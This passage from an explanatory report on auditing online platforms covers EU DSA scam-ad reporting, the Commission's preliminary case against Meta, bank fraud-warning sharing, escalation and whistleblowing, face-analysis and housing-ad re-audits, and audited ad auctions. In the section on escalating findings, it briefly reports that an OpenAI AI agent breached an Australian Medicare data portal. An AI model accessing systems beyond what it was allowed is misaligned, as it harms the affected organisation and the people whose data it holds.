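The most detailed figures come from Debunk.org, a Lithuanian research organisation that became a trusted flagger in March 2025. According to its *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work* (2026), Debunk.org sent Meta 1,468 reports between April and December 2025, and 1,465 of them (99.8%) led to removals. The DSA sets no fixed deadline for decisions. Meta took 75.4 hours on average, with weekly averages ranging from 7.4 hours to 332.8 hours (almost two weeks).

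Trusted flagger status alone can't be credited with the difference between the 29% and 99.8% success rates, because the reports themselves differed. Debunk.org reported networks, averaging about 18 Facebook pages and 4,000 ads per report, and attached archived evidence. BEUC's groups mostly reported single ads, many of which raised questions of consumer credit law. Expertise alone doesn't guarantee success either, since vzbv reported 60 ads on 13 platforms in 2025 and had 28 removed. To isolate the effect of the status, an auditor would need to report a random half of a set of similar ads as a trusted flagger and the rest as an ordinary user.

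Monitoring of hate speech suggests that the outcome of a report depends on the channel used. According to INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content reported through special channels for expert organisations. When ordinary users reported content, Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess it. TikTok took half an hour, but left nearly 80% of the content online.

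Even three days is too slow for some scams. One network in Debunk.org's report impersonated Interpol, Europol and other authorities, and promised to recover money for people who had already been defrauded. Its individual ads often ran for only 6 to 15 hours, so they would have ended long before Meta made a decision if it took the average 75 hours. Reporting such an ad would still be useful if Meta removed the page behind it, since the scammers could no longer use that page for the next ad. Auditors should therefore report advertisers and the links between them as well as individual ads.

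This also means that "ads removed" can overstate the harm prevented. Debunk.org credits its reports with the removal of 5.9 million ads, but many of them had probably already stopped running. The ads had a summed EU reach of 2.34 billion. Debunk.org warns that this is not a number of individuals, but it also writes that ads for "Chicken Road" and similar gambling games reached "over 1,169 billion users across Europe". The comma is presumably a decimal point, but even 1.169 billion is more than the population of Europe.

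### The Commission's case against Meta

An auditor who wants a platform to change its system, not just remove an ad, can complain to a regulator. Under Article 53 of the DSA, users and organisations that represent them can complain to the Digital Services Coordinator in their own country. KommAustria, the Austrian coordinator, says in a press release that it checks these complaints and forwards them to the coordinator responsible for the platform (APA-OTS, *Online-Betrug*, 2026). It says that not every complaint leads directly to a case, but together they can provide a solid basis for supervision across the EU.

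On 21 May 2026, BEUC and 29 member groups in 27 countries used this route to file complaints against Meta, TikTok and Google with the European Commission and national coordinators. In the accompanying letter, *Consumer Groups file DSA complaints against Meta, TikTok and Google* (2026), BEUC also asked for a say if the companies offered commitments to avoid a fine.

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta had broken the DSA by failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam ads. It had opened the investigation in April 2024. The evidence included public sources, Meta's replies to requests for information, and complaints that the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators had passed on. The Commission also lists "internal responses", without explaining what they are.

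The Commission alleges two kinds of failure. The first is that Meta did not properly assess the risk, and in particular did not study closely enough scammers' recurring tactics, such as AI-generated or manipulated ads in which a public figure seems to have profited from an investment.

Second, the Commission says Meta failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of scam ads, often automatically. It also says Meta gave users inadequate tools for reporting the scam ads they noticed, which fits what BEUC found. The Commission takes the lack of change over four annual assessments as a sign that Meta had not learned from experience.

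The Commission wants Meta to assess the risk properly and suggests six measures:

- verify who is behind the ads, for example through identity checks on advertisers
- make it easy for users to report large numbers of suspected scam ads
- use the best available evidence about scammers' tactics in its risk assessments
- exchange warnings about suspicious content with trusted outsiders, including banks
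- give human reviewers enough training and resources
- find and act on scam ads both before and after someone reports them

None of these six comes with a target, such as a maximum share of impressions, so Meta could carry out all of them and people might still see many scam ads.

Meta can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its annual revenue. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at over $200 billion, so the maximum fine would exceed $12 billion if it were based on that year. Meta's documents put its yearly income from "higher risk" scam ads at about $7 billion.

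Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. It told the Associated Press that it had removed 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the past year, and that it already verifies advertisers and uses AI to detect impersonation. According to *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (Markovic, 2026), Meta spokesman Andy Stone stressed that the findings were preliminary and said they did not account for work users don't see. Stone said Meta had removed 92% of the 159 million ads before anyone reported them.

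The 92% is a share of the scam ads Meta removed, so it doesn't measure how many Meta missed. Meta removed the other 8%, about 13 million ads, only after someone had reported them.

### Whose evidence did the Commission use?

KommAustria says that it sent the Commission the study by Auer and colleagues in spring 2026 and that the Commission expressly acknowledged its contribution to the case. The Commission's announcement mentions complaints from the Austrian coordinator but not the study. The study is public, so it could be part of the "publicly available external evidence", but neither statement establishes that it was in the file.

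The same is true of BEUC's reports. BEUC's *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* (2026) says the findings follow evidence BEUC had shared, but the Commission doesn't name BEUC. The investigation was already two years old when both organisations submitted their work, so their work can't have started it, though it may have strengthened or accelerated it. BEUC also wants the Commission to investigate how TikTok and Google deal with scam ads.

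BEUC writes that Meta's September 2024 risk assessment did not contain the words "consumer", "scam" or "fraud", but the Commission says Meta had identified the risk of scam ads in all of its first four assessments. If BEUC is wrong, Meta could use the mistake to cast doubt on the rest of the complaint. BEUC also says consumers lost up to €4.2 billion in 2024, but according to Debunk.org, that figure is the value of all fraudulent payments reported in the European Economic Area, regardless of how the fraud began. Auditors should check such background claims as carefully as their own data.

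### Sharing warnings with banks

A bank may learn of a scam before the platform that advertised it does, because victims call the bank to try to get their money back. It knows which account received the money, but often not which ad the victim saw. The platform knows who placed the ad but not whether anyone lost money. If five customers of one bank name the same website, the bank can warn the platform, which can then remove every ad that leads there. The platform can also tell banks how the advertiser paid, which may help them find other accounts that the scammers use.

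Australian banks already send Meta warnings about scam ads through the Australian Financial Crimes Exchange, a body for sharing information about financial crime. According to Infrastructure Brief, these warnings led Meta to remove around 8,000 scam ads featuring celebrities between April and October 2024. The number of ads removed doesn't show how much money the warnings saved. A mistaken warning could also cause an honest business to lose its ads and its bank account on the same day. Warnings should therefore include the evidence behind them, and businesses should have a way to appeal.

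Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025 to make this kind of cooperation compulsory. Once the government designates an industry, its companies must prevent, detect, disrupt, respond to and report scams, and share intelligence about them. Companies that fail to do so face fines of up to A$50 million. The government plans to designate banks, telecoms companies and social media first.

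In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires the largest social networks and search engines to protect users from fraudulent ads, but the details depend on a code of practice that Ofcom has been drafting. In May 2026, the consumer group Which? said that the legal obligations were not yet in place and that it expected platforms to treat scams as "just another revenue stream" until they were. Auditors can use their findings to influence what the code requires until it is final.

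The EU is close to adopting a Payment Services Regulation that would give platforms a financial reason to act on warnings. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the EU's member states backed it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. A European Parliament committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Subject to conditions, banks would have 15 business days to refund customers who fell for a fraudster posing as their bank.

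Under the deal that negotiators for the Parliament and the member states announced in November 2025, a platform would have to compensate a bank for such a refund if it had known about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. If an auditor reported an ad to the platform on Monday and a customer lost money to it on Friday, the bank could use the report to show that the platform had known. Auditors should therefore keep proof of when they sent each report and what it said.

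This liability would not cover every scam ad. The platform would have to reimburse the bank only if the bank had refunded the customer. The bank might not owe a refund to someone who transferred money to a fake investment site, since that person hasn't necessarily dealt with anyone posing as their bank.

The regulation would also require banks and other payment companies to share fraud data with one another. IT Finanzmagazin's *Die PSR verlangt Betrugsdatenaustausch, doch in Deutschland fehlt die Koordination* (2026) warns that Germany has no body to coordinate the sharing.

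Existing EU law protects some fraud victims. The EU Court of Justice's *Payment services* (2026) summarises the case of a Polish woman who was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her to a copy of her bank's website. She entered her login details, and the thief used them to transfer about €700. The bank refused a refund because it thought she had been grossly negligent. On 15 October 2026 the court ruled that a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent. It can withhold the immediate refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and tells the authorities. If it later proves gross negligence, it can reclaim the money.

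The ruling would help someone whose card details a fake shop stole and used, but not someone who was tricked into making a transfer, because that payment counts as authorised. Auditors should therefore ask victims who made the payment, as well as how much they lost.

### Getting a finding through a company

Internal auditors can reach the people who run the system directly, but a finding can still go unresolved if no team takes responsibility for it. A company can reduce this risk by deciding in advance who handles each type of finding, how long that person has to act, and when the finding should go to someone more senior. The table gives an example for a platform with scam ads.

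| Finding | Owner | Deadline | Goes to a more senior person if |
|---|---|---|---|
| One live scam ad | Shift leader in ad review | Decide within 4 hours | The same video returns |
| Network of linked advertisers | Head of advertiser checks | Pause their ads within 24 hours | Anyone objects because of lost revenue |
| Failed control | Product owner for ad review | Plan a fix within 14 days | Exposure hasn't halved after 60 days |
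| Harm to an outside organisation | Chief executive | Notify the organisation within 72 hours | Always: the board hears at the same time |

The deadlines are invented, though EU data protection law also gives companies 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the authorities. The triggers in the last column are events that staff can observe, because a rule such as "escalate serious cases" would leave the decision to someone who may want to avoid the trouble. An objection about revenue is a useful trigger because it moves the decision to someone who has to answer for both the revenue and the harm. That person should record their reasons so a later auditor can examine them.

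In June 2026 one of OpenAI's AI agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, according to the magazine Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A company that waits until it knows how serious a breach is may delay for weeks, and the affected organisation can't protect itself in the meantime. The deadline for telling outsiders should therefore start when staff first have good reason to suspect a breach.

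Sometimes the person with the power to act on a finding wants to suppress it. Employees then need a protected disclosure, a way to report wrongdoing that legally bars the company from punishing them. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law in areas such as consumer protection and data privacy. They can report to the company, which must confirm receipt within seven days and give feedback within three months, or go straight to an authority. Workers who go public are protected only in certain cases, such as when earlier reports led to no appropriate action or the public is in imminent danger.

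Employees may also disagree with their company about whether talking to an outsider was part of their job. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety, the Associated Press reported. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. The three feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

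The public accounts don't settle who is right. A written agreement on what staff may tell an outside evaluator, and on who decides in doubtful cases, would make such disputes easier to resolve. Employees can't assume the law protects them in these conversations. A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain safety staff at developers of the most advanced AI models when they report a catastrophic risk to the authorities, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but it does not list outside evaluators among the recipients.

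## Do audits change what the audited system does?

An audit has an effect if the system does less harm afterwards than it would have done without the audit. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so auditors have to estimate it.

### What would count as an effect

The auditor first repeats the original measurement with the same definitions, then looks at how similar systems changed over the same period without an audit. Suppose scams made up 3% of ad impressions on the invented platform Plaza before an audit and 2% a year later. On a comparable platform that nobody audited, the share fell from 3% to 2.4%, perhaps because police had broken up a large gang. The estimated effect of the audit is then

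(2% − 3%) − (2.4% − 3%) = −0.4 percentage points

An auditor who looked only at Plaza would have credited the audit with the whole one-point fall. The calculation assumes that the two platforms' scam shares would have changed by the same amount without the audit, which is easier to believe if they had moved together in earlier years.

Mosnar and colleagues warn that audits of TikTok started even a few days apart may reach different findings simply because different videos have become popular.

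The auditor also has to check whether the harm moved elsewhere. Scammers might move to another country, as they did when Taiwan and Singapore required identity checks, or from ads to private messages. If they moved from Plaza to the comparison platform, the scam share there would rise and the audit would seem more effective than it was.

The number of ads a platform removes is much weaker evidence. If Plaza removes 10,000 scam ads after an audit and scammers upload 10,000 copies the same day, Plaza can report a record number of removals while its users see as many scams as before.

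### Face analysis before and after a public audit

In the best-known early test, the Gender Shades study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru examined software that guesses a person's gender from a photo. In May 2017, they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photos of members of parliament with lighter and darker skin. They sent the results to the three companies in December and publicly named the companies in February 2018.

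That August, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies that the first study had not named (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
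| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for women with darker skin, which had been the highest, fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. In 2018, the two unnamed companies had gaps similar to those the named companies had in 2017.

This evidence is encouraging but incomplete. The study has no 2017 measurement for Amazon and Kairos, so it can't show that they improved less than the others. The researchers also didn't choose these two companies at random. They picked Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first study, and Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police. Still, IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, so the audit probably contributed to them.

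The follow-up also shows why the definition of an error has to stay the same. On its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for women with darker skin, but it counted only guesses in which its software was more than 99% confident. The researchers measured 16.97%.

Progress on one task may not carry over to others. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported on 189 face recognition algorithms, which covered most of the industry. When the algorithms checked whether two photos showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. So a company could close the gap an auditor measured on one task and still treat groups unequally on another. A platform could also respond to an audit of investment scams by getting better at detecting those scams but not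 fake shops.

Fixing one harm can also create another. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) sets out five ethical concerns that auditors of face analysis should weigh to avoid adding to the harm they are examining. To make its software more accurate for everyone, IBM built a collection of faces from Flickr photos of people who had not agreed to take part in facial recognition research. An auditor who measured only error rates would have missed this lack of consent.

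The largest change came in June 2020, when IBM left the facial recognition market and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to police. These decisions followed mass protests for racial equality in the United States, so it's impossible to say how much the audits contributed.

### Housing and job ads on Facebook

Housing ads on Facebook have gone through a complete cycle of audit, legal action, technical change and re-audit. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans and other groups from their audiences. Facebook promised to fix the problems, but ProPublica and other researchers kept finding new examples.

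Some of the discrimination came from Facebook's own software. *Measuring the Harms of Personalization through Advertising* (Ali, 2023) describes paired-ad experiments in which job and housing ads reached audiences skewed by gender and race even when the advertiser had targeted broadly.

Facebook agreed to changes in a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group. Outside researchers later tested two of its tools for finding new audiences and still found demographic bias, including in Special Ad Audience. In June 2022 Meta settled a lawsuit with the US Justice Department, agreeing to stop using that tool for housing ads and to build a system that would reduce racial and other disparities in who sees them. It also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. Meta's 2024 revenue averaged that much about every 22 seconds, so the penalty can hardly have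 been the main incentive. The court-supervised duty to change the system was a much stronger one.

Meta calls the result the Variance Reduction System. For each housing ad, it compares two sets of percentages. The eligible share is a group's share of all the ad impressions that the advertiser's chosen audience received in the past 30 days, and the delivered share is the group's share of this ad's impressions. The difference between them, which Meta calls variance, is

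variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of all impressions from women to men to match the eligible shares. To reduce the gap, the system raises or lowers the ad's bids in later auctions. Meta uses the gender that users state, but estimates their race from surnames and postcodes.

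In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets. Among ads with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7% must have a variance of no more than 10% by gender, and 81% must meet the same limit by estimated race. According to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), an independent reviewer confirmed that the system met the agreed standards. That reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, is paid by Meta and recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies. It doesn't run test ads or receive information about costs.

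### What the outside re-audit found

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They ran two copies of each ad for 24 hours, with a budget of $20 per copy, and switched the system on for only one copy by labelling it as a housing ad. The ads promoted a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services rather than housing, because leaving the label off a real housing ad breaks Meta's rules.

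The researchers built their audiences from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The two copies in each pair went to separate audiences so they wouldn't compete with each other. Six ads, two characteristics (race and gender) and three repetitions made 36 pairs.

The system worked by the settlement's measure. It reduced variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by gender had less room to improve because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system.

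These figures depend on an estimate, because outsiders can't see the eligible shares. Imana and colleagues estimated them as the average delivered shares of the copies with the system switched on, so those copies were bound to look fairly close to the target. But the results for the hair product clearly show that the system changed who saw the ads.

| Label on the hair product ad | Share of impressions that went to Black users | Does the settlement set a target? |
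|---|---|---|
| None | 60–65% | No |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | No |
| Housing | 43–44% | Yes |

Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but ads with those labels were delivered almost as unevenly as ads with no label. In this comparison, the company, the ad and the basic technology were the same, and the main known difference was the legal duty. This suggests that a binding target mattered more than having the software. However, the evidence is limited to one ad tested on three audiences, and Meta could have had other reasons for applying the system less strictly.

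The re-audit also found that ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average with the system switched on, and that the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. Because the budget was fixed, the drop in reach alone would raise that cost by about 11%. In four of six comparisons using the hair product ad, both groups saw less of it. Imana and colleagues call this "leveling down", because the gap narrows without either group gaining. If the same happens with real housing ads, some people will hear about fewer homes because of a measure meant to widen access.

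The researchers then tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one for each combination of race and gender. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Most advertisers don't know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to split the budget for them. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal numbers of impressions. But the experiment shows that the extra cost comes from Meta's design and could be avoided without giving up fairness.

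The settlement itself has some weaknesses. It counts impressions instead of people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. It also gives every ad above the minimum size the same weight. Meta is allowed to miss the 10% target for race on 19% of ads, and nothing prevents these from being the largest ads. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% had 78.9% of the impressions. Imana and colleagues describe this as a loophole but do not claim to have found Meta using it.

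Almost nine years passed between ProPublica's first report and the re-audit. The audits exposed the problem, but Facebook's voluntary promises did not solve it, and the most clearly demonstrated improvement followed a lawsuit. According to the Justice Department, court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026. Repeating the paired ads after that date would show whether the improvement lasts without oversight.

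### Building audits into the ad auction

The Facebook case depended on a government suing one company over one kind of ad. In *Audited Auctions*, Parker, Maayan and colleagues (2026) propose making audits part of the auction, so that harmful advertisers have a financial reason to stay away. Their model covers auctions in which the highest bidders win the available slots and pay the highest losing bid.

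An advertiser who wins a slot gains

value of the slot − price − expected penalty

where the expected penalty depends on how much harm the ad does to other people. Suppose a scammer expects to make €150 from a slot that costs €80. Without audits, the scammer gains €70. With an expected penalty of €100, the scammer loses €30 on average and has no reason to bid.

The auctioneer doesn't need to audit everyone. If it audits 5% of bidders at random, the penalty for those it audits has to be

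€100 / 0.05 = €2,000

The scammer then gains €70 in 95% of cases and loses €1,930 in the other 5%, which again averages a loss of €30.

Parker and colleagues study two kinds of audit. In a participant audit, anyone who bids may have to pay a penalty, even if they don't win. The penalty doesn't depend on the size of the bid, so advertisers who still take part have no reason to change their bids. In a recipient audit, only winners may have to pay, so advertisers lower their bids to allow for the expected penalty. The recipient audit suits scam ads better because only ads that run can deceive people.

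If the expected penalty under a recipient audit equals the harm an ad would cause, the slot goes to the ad with the greatest net benefit to society. For example, suppose a scammer values a slot at €15 and would cause €50 of harm, while an honest shop values it at €10 and would cause none. In an ordinary auction the scammer wins, and society is €35 worse off. With an expected penalty of €50, the slot is worth −€35 to the scammer, so the shop wins and society gains €10.

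A participant audit is less precise because the highest remaining bidder still wins. It may therefore be best to keep out an ad that does slightly more good than harm if that ad would outbid a much better one.

### What the simulations can show

Parker and colleagues simulated auctions using 11,853 posts on X that had Community Notes, which users add to posts they consider misleading or want to defend. They used the notes and other users' ratings of them to estimate each post's harm, and the number of likes, replies, reposts and clicks to estimate its value to an advertiser. In each auction, 8 or 16 posts competed for up to eight slots.

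Both kinds of audit improved on the ordinary auction in nearly all settings. With the harm scale that best matched earlier research, participant audits added about $20 of benefit per auction and recipient audits about $52. Making each unit of harm about 3.6 times as costly raised these gains to $430 and $621. Changing this one uncertain assumption therefore increased the gain from participant audits more than twentyfold.

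Parker and colleagues multiplied such gains by roughly 89,000 political ads a month, the number on Facebook in 2018, and suggested a benefit on the order of $1–10 million a month. They warn that this is only an illustration and not accurate enough for a reliable forecast. The warning is justified because the calculation combines posts from one platform with ad numbers from another, and many of the posts were probably not ads. The notes also mainly capture misinformation, not financial loss.

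The simulations also assume that the auctioneer knows exactly how harmful each post is, so they can show what perfect audits would achieve but not whether real audits would be good enough.

### When penalties drive out the wrong advertisers

Parker and colleagues show how inaccurate audits could make things worse. In their example, a helpful advertiser values an ad slot at 1 and a harmful one values it at 2. The auctioneer audits each with 10% probability. Audits wrongly penalise the helpful advertiser 40% of the time and correctly penalise the harmful one 50% of the time.

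The harmful advertiser leaves once the penalty exceeds 2 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 40. But the helpful one leaves once it exceeds 1 / (0.1 × 0.4) = 25, so any penalty high enough to drive out the harmful advertiser also drives out the helpful one. To avoid this, audits would have to penalise the helpful advertiser less than half as often as the harmful one, in this case less than 25% of the time.

The necessary penalty is also 20 times what the slot is worth to the harmful advertiser. Parker and colleagues note that such large penalties may be infeasible, and that they are hardest on people who have little money or can't take risks. A small shop might stop advertising because one mistaken audit could bankrupt it, while a large company could treat the same penalty as a business expense. More accurate or more frequent audits would allow smaller penalties but would cost more.

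### Would it work against scam ads?

Setting the right penalty requires knowing how much harm an ad causes, and a platform usually doesn't know. Victims often lose their money days after seeing the ad, following a private chat and a bank transfer. The platform could use an average loss for each type of scam, based on data from banks, but this would penalise some advertisers too much and others too little.

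Many scammers also wouldn't pay, because they use stolen identities and can abandon an account as soon as a bill arrives. If Plaza audited 5% of bidders but collected only one penalty in ten, it would have to charge €100 / (0.05 × 0.1) = €20,000 to keep the expected penalty at €100. Raising the penalty might not help, because a larger bill gives scammers more reason to abandon the account.

Plaza could ask for a deposit before an advertiser's first campaign. A deposit of €2,000 would cover the penalty in the original example, but it would shut out many small businesses. If Plaza audited half of new advertisers instead of 5%, a deposit of €200 would be enough. Frequent audits with modest penalties are therefore more practical than rare audits with large ones when advertisers can vanish. Plaza could also charge penalties to the agencies that sell access to ad accounts, since an established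 agency can't disappear so easily.

The auctioneer's revenue from the ads is a harder problem. In the model, the auctioneer wants the best result for society, but Meta limited how much revenue its enforcement team could cost the company. Meta's higher prices for advertisers suspected of fraud resemble the model's penalties, but they depend on the estimated probability of fraud, not on the harm done. A platform that kept the penalties would also profit from having harmful advertisers. An independent body should therefore conduct the audits, and the penalties should go to victims.

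Regulators can apply the same arithmetic to the platform. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum fine Meta faces under the DSA would exceed $12 billion. If Meta put the chance of such a fine at 10% a year, the expected cost would be about $1.2 billion a year. According to its documents, "higher risk" scam ads brought in $7 billion a year. Meta would lose less than that by removing them, because other advertisers would buy much of the space. But the threat of a fine alone would make removal more profitable only if the loss were below $1.2 billion a year.
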